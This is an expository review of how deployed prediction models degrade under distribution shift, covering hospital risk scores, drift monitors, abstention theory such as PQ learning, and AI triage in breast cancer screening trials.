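Some systems cannot produce a surge of alerts because they flag a fixed share of people. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks more than five million veterans by predicted risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the veterans' actual outcomes.

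The scores from the end of 2019 and the end of 2020 both flagged 10% of veterans, because the threshold is a rank and not a fixed level of risk. The workload therefore stayed the same while the quality of the list declined. The share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, and the share of all veterans with either outcome who had been flagged in advance fell from 50.2% to 48.0%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the second drop meant about 3,500 fewer at-risk veterans on the list, but the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so it may be due to chance.

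Part of the first change occurred because hospital stays and deaths within 90 days became slightly rarer, falling from 3.13% to 2.97% of veterans. If the model had kept flagging 50.2% of these events, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.9%. The remaining 0.6 points of the drop came from poorer ranking.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018, which supports the view that the pandemic caused the later decline. The inputs that changed most included office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions and laboratory results, much as in the Pennsylvania study. But retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline. The study found a modest loss of performance in a very large system, but it did not break down errors by score, so it is unclear how confident the additional errors were.

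### Losses that depend on the measure

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, found a much larger decline in models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital after an operation. They built 269 models from the records of 102,666 operations in Munich between 2014 and 2019. They tested the models on patients from January to March 2020 and again on patients from April and May, during the first wave.

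The average AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This area averages precision, the share of flagged patients who die, over thresholds that catch anywhere from a few deaths to nearly all of them. About 1% of patients died in each period, so random guessing would give an area of roughly 0.01.

The two measures can diverge widely when deaths are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients die and a model gives those 10 the highest scores. Its AUC is 1, and a threshold can flag all 10 and nobody else. If 40 survivors then move above all the patients who die, the AUC falls only to 950/990 = 0.96, because the other 950 survivors still rank below those patients. But catching all 10 deaths now means flagging 50 patients, so precision falls from 100% to 20%. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*,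 another study of deaths around surgery, reports a drastic fall in precision-recall performance for one type of model while its AUC barely changed.

Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving recent patients more weight, training only on the last six months before 2020, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these steps prevented the decline. The size of the loss is uncertain because the April and May group included only about 22 deaths. The models were not guiding care. The results show that the models got worse at ranking patients, but not how many of the patients who died had received very low risk scores.

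The performance of other models changed little over the same period. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, with more than 180,000 cases at each. They found no significant change in AUC from year to year and no surge of alerts during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury, and the shift did not significantly change the models' estimated benefit for clinical decisions.

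Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company. They also compared whole years, and an annual average would dilute a short disturbance like the rise in Epic's alerts, which developed over about three weeks. Still, the German results suggest that the pandemic did not disrupt every hospital model. Its effect seems to have depended on the patients at each hospital and on whether a model's inputs reflected their health or their use of care.

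### Card payments and groceries

Businesses also had models trained on habits that changed in 2020. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) compares methods for finding fraudulent online card payments in two countries, using data from 2018 and 2020. LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees and learns from payments already labelled as fraudulent or genuine, did substantially worse on the 2020 data. The performance of anomaly detectors, which look for unusual payments, fell less, but it had been poor to begin with. LightGBM was still the best method on most of the 2020 data.

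That is a useful warning about judging a method by its stability, since a detector that finds little fraud in ordinary times has little performance to lose. The comparison is weaker evidence about the pandemic itself, because two years separate the datasets and fraudsters and shoppers would have changed some of their habits anyway. It also measures overall performance, not how many fraudulent payments passed with a high score for being genuine.

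The grocery delivery company Instacart is a clearer case of sudden change. Its model predicts whether each product will be on the shelf at a particular shop, and the app suggests choosing a replacement when the score is low. In March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser and staple foods. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Instacart also describes a growing gap between predicted and actual availability as supply problems and labour shortages made stock levels change faster.

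Engineers retrained the model on at most ten days of data, rather than several weeks, and updated its scores every hour instead of every three. Accuracy had recovered to about 85% by June. Using only recent data made the model more current but gave it fewer examples to learn from, a trade-off the company accepted while shopping habits kept changing.

In this system, a confident error is a high score for a product that turns out to be missing, because the customer gets no suggestion to pick a replacement. The published accuracy figures combine high and low scores, so they do not show how many errors were of this kind. Instacart was well placed to find these errors because its shoppers marked each item as found or not found, whatever the model had predicted, a record that a hospital lacks if it leaves accepted X-rays unread. The company therefore learned about its mistakes within days and had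 fresh labels for retraining.

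## Alarms that watch all incoming cases instead of single ones

A drift monitor compares a batch of recent cases with a batch of older ones and raises an alarm when they differ. It needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can run it even on X-rays that nobody reads. It can also reveal changes that a novelty detector would miss. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give the example of a product developed on images of varying quality but used mostly by hospitals with poorer images. Each image may resemble some of the training images, even though the share of poorer images is higher than in training.

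### Comparing two batches

The older cases form the reference batch, usually from a period when the model was known to work. Comparing raw pixels is impractical, so the monitor first turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. This can be a neural network's features or the classifier's output probabilities. A two-sample test then checks whether both batches could plausibly have come from the same source.

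One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a similarity function that equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the recent batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same source, cases are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose each image is represented by a single number x, and the similarity of two images is exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²). The reference batch contains 2 and 2, and the recent batch 0 and 4. Both batches average 2, so comparing averages would miss the difference. But the average similarity, counting each image's similarity to itself, is 1 within the reference batch, 0.5 within the recent batch and 0.018 between them. MMD² is therefore about 1.46.

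Two batches from the same source also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the monitor pools the cases, shuffles them into two new batches and recalculates MMD, perhaps 999 times. If 20 of the 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 20) / (1 + 999) = 0.021. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 gives a false alarm in about one test in 20, or about 18 times a year with one test a day.

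### What a hospital can do after an alarm

After an alarm, a hospital can raise the confidence threshold, which lowers coverage, or stop acting on the model's predictions until it finds the cause. The alarm does not identify the wrong predictions, because the p-value describes the whole batch. In the earlier example, a new scanner raised daily errors among the X-ray service's 9,000 accepted cases from 60 to 300. To correct all 300, radiologists would have to read every X-ray, ten times their usual workload. If they read a random 1,000 of the accepted cases, they would find about 33 errors, which would confirm the problem but leave about 267 uncorrected.

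Adapting the hospital's model with the unlabelled cases that set off the alarm may not make it more robust. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on intensive-care records in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. A sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 had an AUC 0.090 lower on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 new patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss about one more case than before. Adding up to 1,500 unlabelled recent patients to the training data did not make models more robust than ordinary training on records from 2008–2016.

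Unlabelled images helped Srivastava and colleagues adapt a network to retinal photographs from India. A new camera may be easier to correct for than a decade of changes in patients, treatment and record-keeping.

### Chest X-rays in Ontario

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from January 2016 to December 2020. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier produced one output for each of 14 kinds of finding. The three monitors all used MMD. One compared image features from an autoencoder, another compared the classifier's outputs, and the third combined the two.

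The researchers repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier month to see how the combined monitor responded to COVID-19. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed fairly stable through the first wave. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay.

The stable AUC does not prove that the model was safe. Software had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the AUC covered only 14 findings. The study did not count confident errors, so it is unclear whether they became more common when the alarm went off.

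Kore and colleagues also simulated changes by replacing part of a 4,000-image batch with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined monitor to detect a change, but it took 30% for patients over 65. A group's rarity does not consistently explain such differences. The younger group was rarer than the older one (6% of patients versus 62%), but the monitor detected extra inpatients, who were 57% of patients, more easily than extra outpatients, who were 19%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a monitor protects all groups equally.

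Detection also depended on batch size. When the researchers added male patients to batches of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once men had replaced 40% of the batch. If half the patients were originally men, that would raise their share to 70%, a large change for a monitor to miss. The monitor detected COVID-19 in batches of 500, so the number of images a hospital needs depends on how much the change alters the images.

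After the researchers excluded more than half of the original collection, the study's images averaged 131 a day across the three sites. The table shows how long a batch takes to fill at that rate and at two others.

| Chest X-rays a day | 500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the example service) | 1.2 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 131 (the Ontario study) | 4 days | 31 days |
| 20 (a small hospital) | 25 days | 200 days |

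If the small hospital accepts 90% of its cases, it will have acted on 3,600 predictions by the time it has collected 4,000 new images. At the error rates from the scanner example, about 120 of those predictions would be confident errors, compared with 24 before the change.

Larger batches can hide a brief change by diluting it. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a moving 14-day window, the monitor flagged April 2020, during the first wave. Updating the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved its performance during the pandemic, but the update required patients' outcomes, unlike the method that Guo and colleagues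 tested.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes

A change in the data can set off an alarm without affecting any prediction. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) therefore ask separately whether a monitor can detect a change, whether the change affects the model's output, and whether it makes the predictions worse.

The tests used two public chest X-ray networks. In each network, the final layer calculates 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal features. One monitor tracked the features, compressed to 64 numbers, and the other tracked five of the raw output scores. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 others.

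As a control, Badea and colleagues changed the features in a way that left every output the same. This is possible because changes to different features can cancel out in a weighted sum. For example, if a score is 3a − b, an image with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 5. Adding 1 to a and 3 to b gives 3 × 3 − 4, which is also 5. The researchers found a direction in which such changes cancelled out for all 18 outputs, then moved every image's features along it by three different amounts in each network.

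The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the score monitor in none. No output changed by more than a ten-trillionth. The alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but that change did not affect any prediction, confidence value or routing decision.

The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, and tested each alteration on both networks. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these 60 tests and the score monitor in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images. So in at least 27 of the 60 tests, only the feature monitor detected the change.

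The measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). When used to predict how much each alteration would worsen this score, the average change in the output probabilities had a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average harm every time. Signals based on the features did no better than guessing the average.

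The result reversed for loss of AUC. A feature-based MMD signal had 43% lower error than guessing, while the probability signal had 63% higher error than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a monitor. For confidence-based routing, the most relevant harm would be a rise in selective risk, which the study did not measure.

Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner and image processing when a feature alarm goes off but the outputs haven't changed. They would want evidence from the outputs, from labelled cases or from a rule set in advance before sending cases to human review or withdrawing the model. But stable outputs don't prove safety. If patients with a new disease replace some of the pneumonia patients and get the same scores, the score monitor won't detect the change.

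The tests used artificial alterations and fairly weak networks, whose AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 were below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Two stronger networks gave the same result in the control test.

Some newer monitors are designed to detect harm directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a monitor that provably detects worsening performance and ignores harmless shifts, under certain assumptions about the change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-generated ones to estimate the current error rate. This method limits false alarms without making assumptions about the data, but someone has to supply the true labels.

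### Control charts

Statistical process control is a set of methods that factories use to detect faults in production. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) applies it to medical images. The researchers, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, scored each image for its similarity to the training data and plotted the daily average.

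The simplest chart raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations from day to day:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here xᵢ is the value on day i, μ is the usual mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, often four standard deviations. A second sum tracks downward changes.

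If the daily value rises permanently by one standard deviation, each day adds an average of half a standard deviation to S after the allowance is subtracted, so S passes the limit on about the ninth day. The simpler chart raises an alarm only on days when chance adds at least two more standard deviations. This has a 2.3% probability each day, so the average wait is about 44 days.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one test, the share of CT images taken from the wrong angle rose from 0–1% to 3–5% on day 31. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The simpler chart raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. In another test, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day that images other than chest X-rays rose to 2–4% of the total.

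CUSUM also quickly detected when children's X-rays began to make up 3–5% of a stream of adult ones, though it had given some false alarms beforehand. Flagging single images worked less well here, because the detector caught 85% of the children's images but also flagged 15% of the adults'. On a day with four children and 96 adults, it would flag about three children and 14 adults.

These alarms came much sooner than the Ontario results would suggest for 100 images a day, but most of the changes were easier to see. For the CT test, the researchers had even trained the network on labelled examples of the wrong angles. A new lung disease could take much longer to detect. The charts do not identify the cause of a change, and the study did not test any response to an alarm.

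### PQ learning: guarantees from abstaining on single cases

A batch of unlabelled new cases can do more than set off an alarm. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a model can use one to decide when to abstain, with a guaranteed limit on its errors. They called the approach PQ learning, after P, the distribution of training cases, and Q, the distribution of new ones. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q, and produces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. With high probability, both of these shares are small:

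- the share of new cases that the system accepts and gets wrong
- the share of cases like the training data on which it abstains

The unlabelled cases are essential. In the paper's example, a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Each new scan may look normal by itself, but a large cluster of similar scans is suspicious. A confidence threshold set in advance cannot respond to the cluster. If 95% confidence in "normal" is enough for one such scan to skip human review, a thousand similar scans with the same confidence will skip it too.

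Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Search for an alternative classifier that agrees with it on every training case but disagrees on many of the new cases.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining new cases.

Suppose two rules fit all the training scans, but one labels the new cluster "normal" and the other labels it "abnormal". The training data cannot show which is right, so the system sends the cluster to a person.

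The proof works because the true rule also fits every training case. If the classifier were wrong on many of the accepted new cases, the true rule would be an alternative that disagrees with it there, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also rejects few familiar cases, because every alternative agrees with the classifier on the training data.

This guarantee needs a great deal of data. With n labelled and n unlabelled cases, the limit on the share of familiar cases rejected is approximately

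ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n)

and the limit on the share of new cases accepted in error is 2ε. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifier is. A linear rule based on nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 cases of each kind, the formula guarantees only that at most 20% of new cases are accepted errors and at most 10% of familiar cases are rejected. Lowering the error limit to 1% would take about 60 million cases of each kind. A better algorithm could improve the constants, but the paper proves that halving the limit takes about four times as much data in the worst case. Image networks are far more flexible than a nine-measurement rule, so the formula gives no useful limit for them.

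The share of new cases sent to review also has no fixed limit. It can be as high as the rejection rate on familiar cases plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a new scanner makes every image distinguishable from the old ones, the distance is 1 and the system may send every new image to review, even if the classifier would have been right.

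The guarantee assumes that the correct label for a given image stays the same and that some rule of the chosen type labels every case correctly. If the best rule has an error rate of η on both old and new cases, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates that are both much below √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the abstentions may fall mainly on groups missing from the training data. In such cases they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

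*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) adapts the method by giving each abstention a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to create an alarm for harmful shifts.

### Testable distribution shift: accepting or rejecting the whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a system that either rejects a whole batch of new cases or accepts it and supplies a classifier with a guaranteed low error rate on that batch. If the new cases follow the same distribution as the training cases, the system must accept with high probability. Under the basic definition, it may reject a batch that differs from the training cases only in harmless ways.

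One test compares the average of each feature in the old and new data, then the averages of products of two features, three features and so on. If all of these match closely, then for certain types of rule, errors cannot be much more common on the new data than on the old. The number of comparisons grows quickly as more features are multiplied together. With 100 features, there are 5,150 averages for products of up to two features and about 4.6 million for products of up to four.

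No such test can detect a change in which diagnosis an image indicates. Suppose a shadow indicates pneumonia at one hospital and an old scar at another, and the images are otherwise identical. A model trained at the first hospital would misdiagnose the shadow at the second, but the test would find no difference between the two sets of unlabelled images. The guarantee therefore includes an unavoidable term that depends on λ, the lowest combined error rate that a single rule could achieve on the old and new data.

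Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an algorithm that rejects whole batches can be converted into one that rejects single cases, and vice versa, even though rejecting a batch seems much less informative. When a test rejects a batch, it has found some difference between old and new cases. Repeating the test on smaller and smaller groups can show which cases are responsible. In principle, a batch alarm can therefore be used to find the unfamiliar cases, though not all of those will be errors.

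The conversion works for any training data, but both tasks are computationally hard when nothing is assumed about the data. Even for linear rules, an efficient solution would solve a long-standing problem in learning theory that was open when the paper appeared in May 2026. Efficient algorithms therefore need assumptions about the training data, such as that the features follow a bell curve, and a hospital's images may not satisfy them.

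Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster PQ algorithms for several types of rule under such assumptions. They also give a limit on accepted errors when no rule is perfect:

error on new data + (error on old data + lowest possible error on old data) / rejection rate + a small remainder

The first two errors are those of the rule with the lowest combined error on old and new data, and the rejection rate is the largest share of familiar cases that the system is allowed to send to review. If all three errors are 1% and the rejection rate is 5%, the limit is 1% + 2% / 0.05 = 41%, plus the remainder. Raising the rejection rate to 20% lowers the limit to 11%, plus the remainder. These are worst-case limits, and actual error rates could be much lower, but a hospital would need labelled cases to find out.

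## Breast screening: cancers in examinations that AI scored as safe

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms (breast X-rays). In many European programmes, two radiologists read every examination, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. More than 99% of examinations are negative and radiologists are in short supply, so some programmes now use an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each examination.

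The AI score measures how suspicious an examination looks, so a very low score amounts to high confidence that the examination is normal. A confident error is a cancer in an examination that scores below the programme's threshold. In a Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read most examinations. In a Spanish trial, the AI strategy left low-scoring examinations unread. A German scheme called decision referral tags the least suspicious examinations as normal, warns the radiologist about the most suspicious ones and gives no advice on the rest.

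Unlike the X-ray service in the earlier examples, a screening programme eventually finds out about some of its confident errors. Radiologists may still read the low-scoring examinations, or a missed tumour may cause symptoms, be diagnosed, and be recorded in a cancer registry.

### Decision referral on past mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral with mammograms from the German screening programme. If the AI's score for an examination was below a lower threshold, the examination counted as normal. A score above an upper threshold triggered the "safety net", a warning designed to appear only after a radiologist has called the examination normal. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every normal tag and every warning.

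The researchers developed the system at six screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. They set the lower threshold by choosing what share of cancers in the validation data could fall below it. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged and specificity is the share of healthy women not flagged.

| Cancers allowed below the threshold | Examinations correctly tagged normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
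|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 2% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 3% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| One radiologist, no AI | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |

At the 3% setting, the researchers' main example, about 84 of the 2,793 cancers would be tagged normal if the threshold worked as it did on the validation data. Sensitivity still rose because a single radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers, and the safety net caught more of those than were lost through normal tagging.

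Radiologists had found every cancer in this test during ordinary double reading, so the simulation cannot measure how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists would miss. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

### PRAIM: 45 cancers with a normal tag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of Vara's AI system in routine use at 12 German sites. The study covered 461,818 women from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use the viewer that displayed the AI's results.

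The AI tagged 262,055 examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers, about one in every 5,800 examinations and 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers detected in the study. Cancers that the radiologists also missed will appear only in the follow-up, which takes two to three years.

The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less likely to find cancers. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither did, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. The difference in detection could be due to chance, because there were so few cancers, or to which examinations radiologists chose to read in the viewer.

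The safety net addressed the opposite error, leading to the diagnosis of 204 cancers in examinations that a radiologist had first called normal. After adjusting for the radiologists' choice of viewer, Eisemann and colleagues estimated a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with similar recall rates.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The AI group's advantage in detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. A programme could keep the safety net, and the 204 cancers gained with it, while still having people read the normal examinations. The choice is therefore between finding the 20 cancers that would otherwise be missed and saving reading time and unnecessary recalls.

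### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI system that scores examinations from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations scored 8 or more.

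In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The system failed to score examinations from 306 of these women.

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
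| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A single radiologist caught the 36 cancers with scores below 10. MASAI doesn't directly show how many more a second reader would have found, but Norwegian data allow a rough estimate. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran the same version of Transpara on 122,969 past examinations in which double reading had found 752 cancers. With only one reader for scores of 1 to 7, six of the 752 would have been missed. At that rate, a second reader would have found about two more cancers among MASAI's 30,464 examinations.

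*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers detected with AI and 262 without over the whole trial, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the groups' interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last examination. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group screened without AI (about 93).

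The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance, but did not establish a decrease. It also tested single reading and the AI's marks together, so any cancers missed through single reading are offset in the totals by cancers found with the help of the marks.

### Leaving low-scoring examinations unread

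Larsen and colleagues also estimated the loss if nobody read the lowest-scoring examinations and two radiologists read the rest.

| Scores left unread | Reading saved | Cancers lost, of 752 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 17 |
| 1–7 | 70% | 33 |
| 1–9 | 90% | 99 |

For examinations scored 1 to 7, having one reader instead of none would catch 27 of the 33 cancers. MASAI's results are therefore weak evidence for removing the last reader.

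AITIC, a Spanish trial published in March 2026, tested that step. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara classified the 19,917 examinations it scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with its help.

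The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. Of the 24 that only the standard strategy found, 11 were in low-scoring examinations that the AI strategy had left unread. The other 13 had scores of 8 or more, so radiologists had seen those examinations with AI support and still missed the cancer. If the AI strategy had been used alone, the 11 cancers in unread examinations would have gone unnoticed until a later screening round or until the women had symptoms. The counts leave out any cancers that both strategies missed.

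The AI strategy raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this result met the trial's noninferiority test, but OncoDaily reports that it failed. Failure is consistent with the figures, since the relative rise was 14.8% and the trial permitted 5%.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations that used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast. The next table compares known cancers per 10,000 low-scoring examinations. The examination counts for Norway and AITIC are estimates based on the reported reductions in reading workload.

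| Study | Examinations scored as safe | Cancers found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 262,055 | 45 | 1.7 |
| MASAI, scores 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Norway, scores 1–7 | 86,100 | 33 | 3.8 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammograms | 10,760 | 2 | 1.9 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 9,150 | 9 | 9.8 |

The tomosynthesis rate is based on nine cancers, but it is five times the rate for ordinary mammograms in the same trial. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more subtle cancers on these images and so detect more of the ones the AI missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a more favourable result from 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations, where AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers.

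### Interval cancers as a late and partial record

All the rates in the last table include only cancers that a radiologist found. Counting interval cancers adds some that everyone missed, but these can take two years to appear, and many were invisible at screening.

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 cases, radiologists judged that eight were clear misses and 19 had shown no sign. A low AI score on a mammogram with no visible sign of the cancer is still a wrong prediction, but sending it to a radiologist would not have helped.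 Interval cancer counts also leave out slow-growing tumours that cause no symptoms before the next screening round, when they are counted as newly detected.

Counting later diagnoses can greatly raise the apparent error rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54% and the first radiologist's was 44%. Leibig and colleagues, who counted only screen-detected cancers, reported sensitivities of 85% for their AI working alone and 87% for a radiologist. The two studies also used different AI systems in different countries, so follow-up explains only part of the gap.

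An AI can also get better at detecting the cancers that radiologists find without getting better at detecting the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara. The newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

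If 45% of MASAI's interval cancers also had a score of 10, about 45 of the 82 in the AI group were in examinations with lower scores and only one reader. This rough estimate is close to the 50 or so cancers that single readers would have found over the whole trial at the rate in the safety analysis. Two readers would probably also have missed many of the 45, since the control group had 93 interval cancers despite double reading. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's examinations, which will allow a direct comparison at each score.

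Follow-up could change PRAIM's results considerably. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If that still holds, the 2,881 cancers found in PRAIM imply about 1,200 interval cancers. If a fifth of those women had a normal tag, that would be about 240 cancers, more than five times the 45 that radiologists found in examinations with that tag.

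### Adding a measure of uncertainty

Some researchers let the AI decide only when a separate measure of uncertainty is low. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 2025 test of this approach by Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 Dutch examinations, which included 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. The AI estimated a probability of malignancy and, if its uncertainty was low enough, cleared or recalled the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination.

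Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, with detection and recall comparable to full double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows the one screen-detected cancer that the AI would have missed under a version of the rule based on entropy. For a probability p, entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and only 0.14 when p is 2% or 98%. A limit on entropy is therefore equivalent to two thresholds on p, much as in decision referral, and a cancer that the AI gave a probability of 1% would still pass as a certain normal. The low number of misses may be due more to the AI deciding so few cases than to the new measure. It decided only 38% of cases, while PRAIM's system tagged 57% as normal. Verboom said in RSNA's press release that screening was "not there yet" on leaving normal examinations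 unread.

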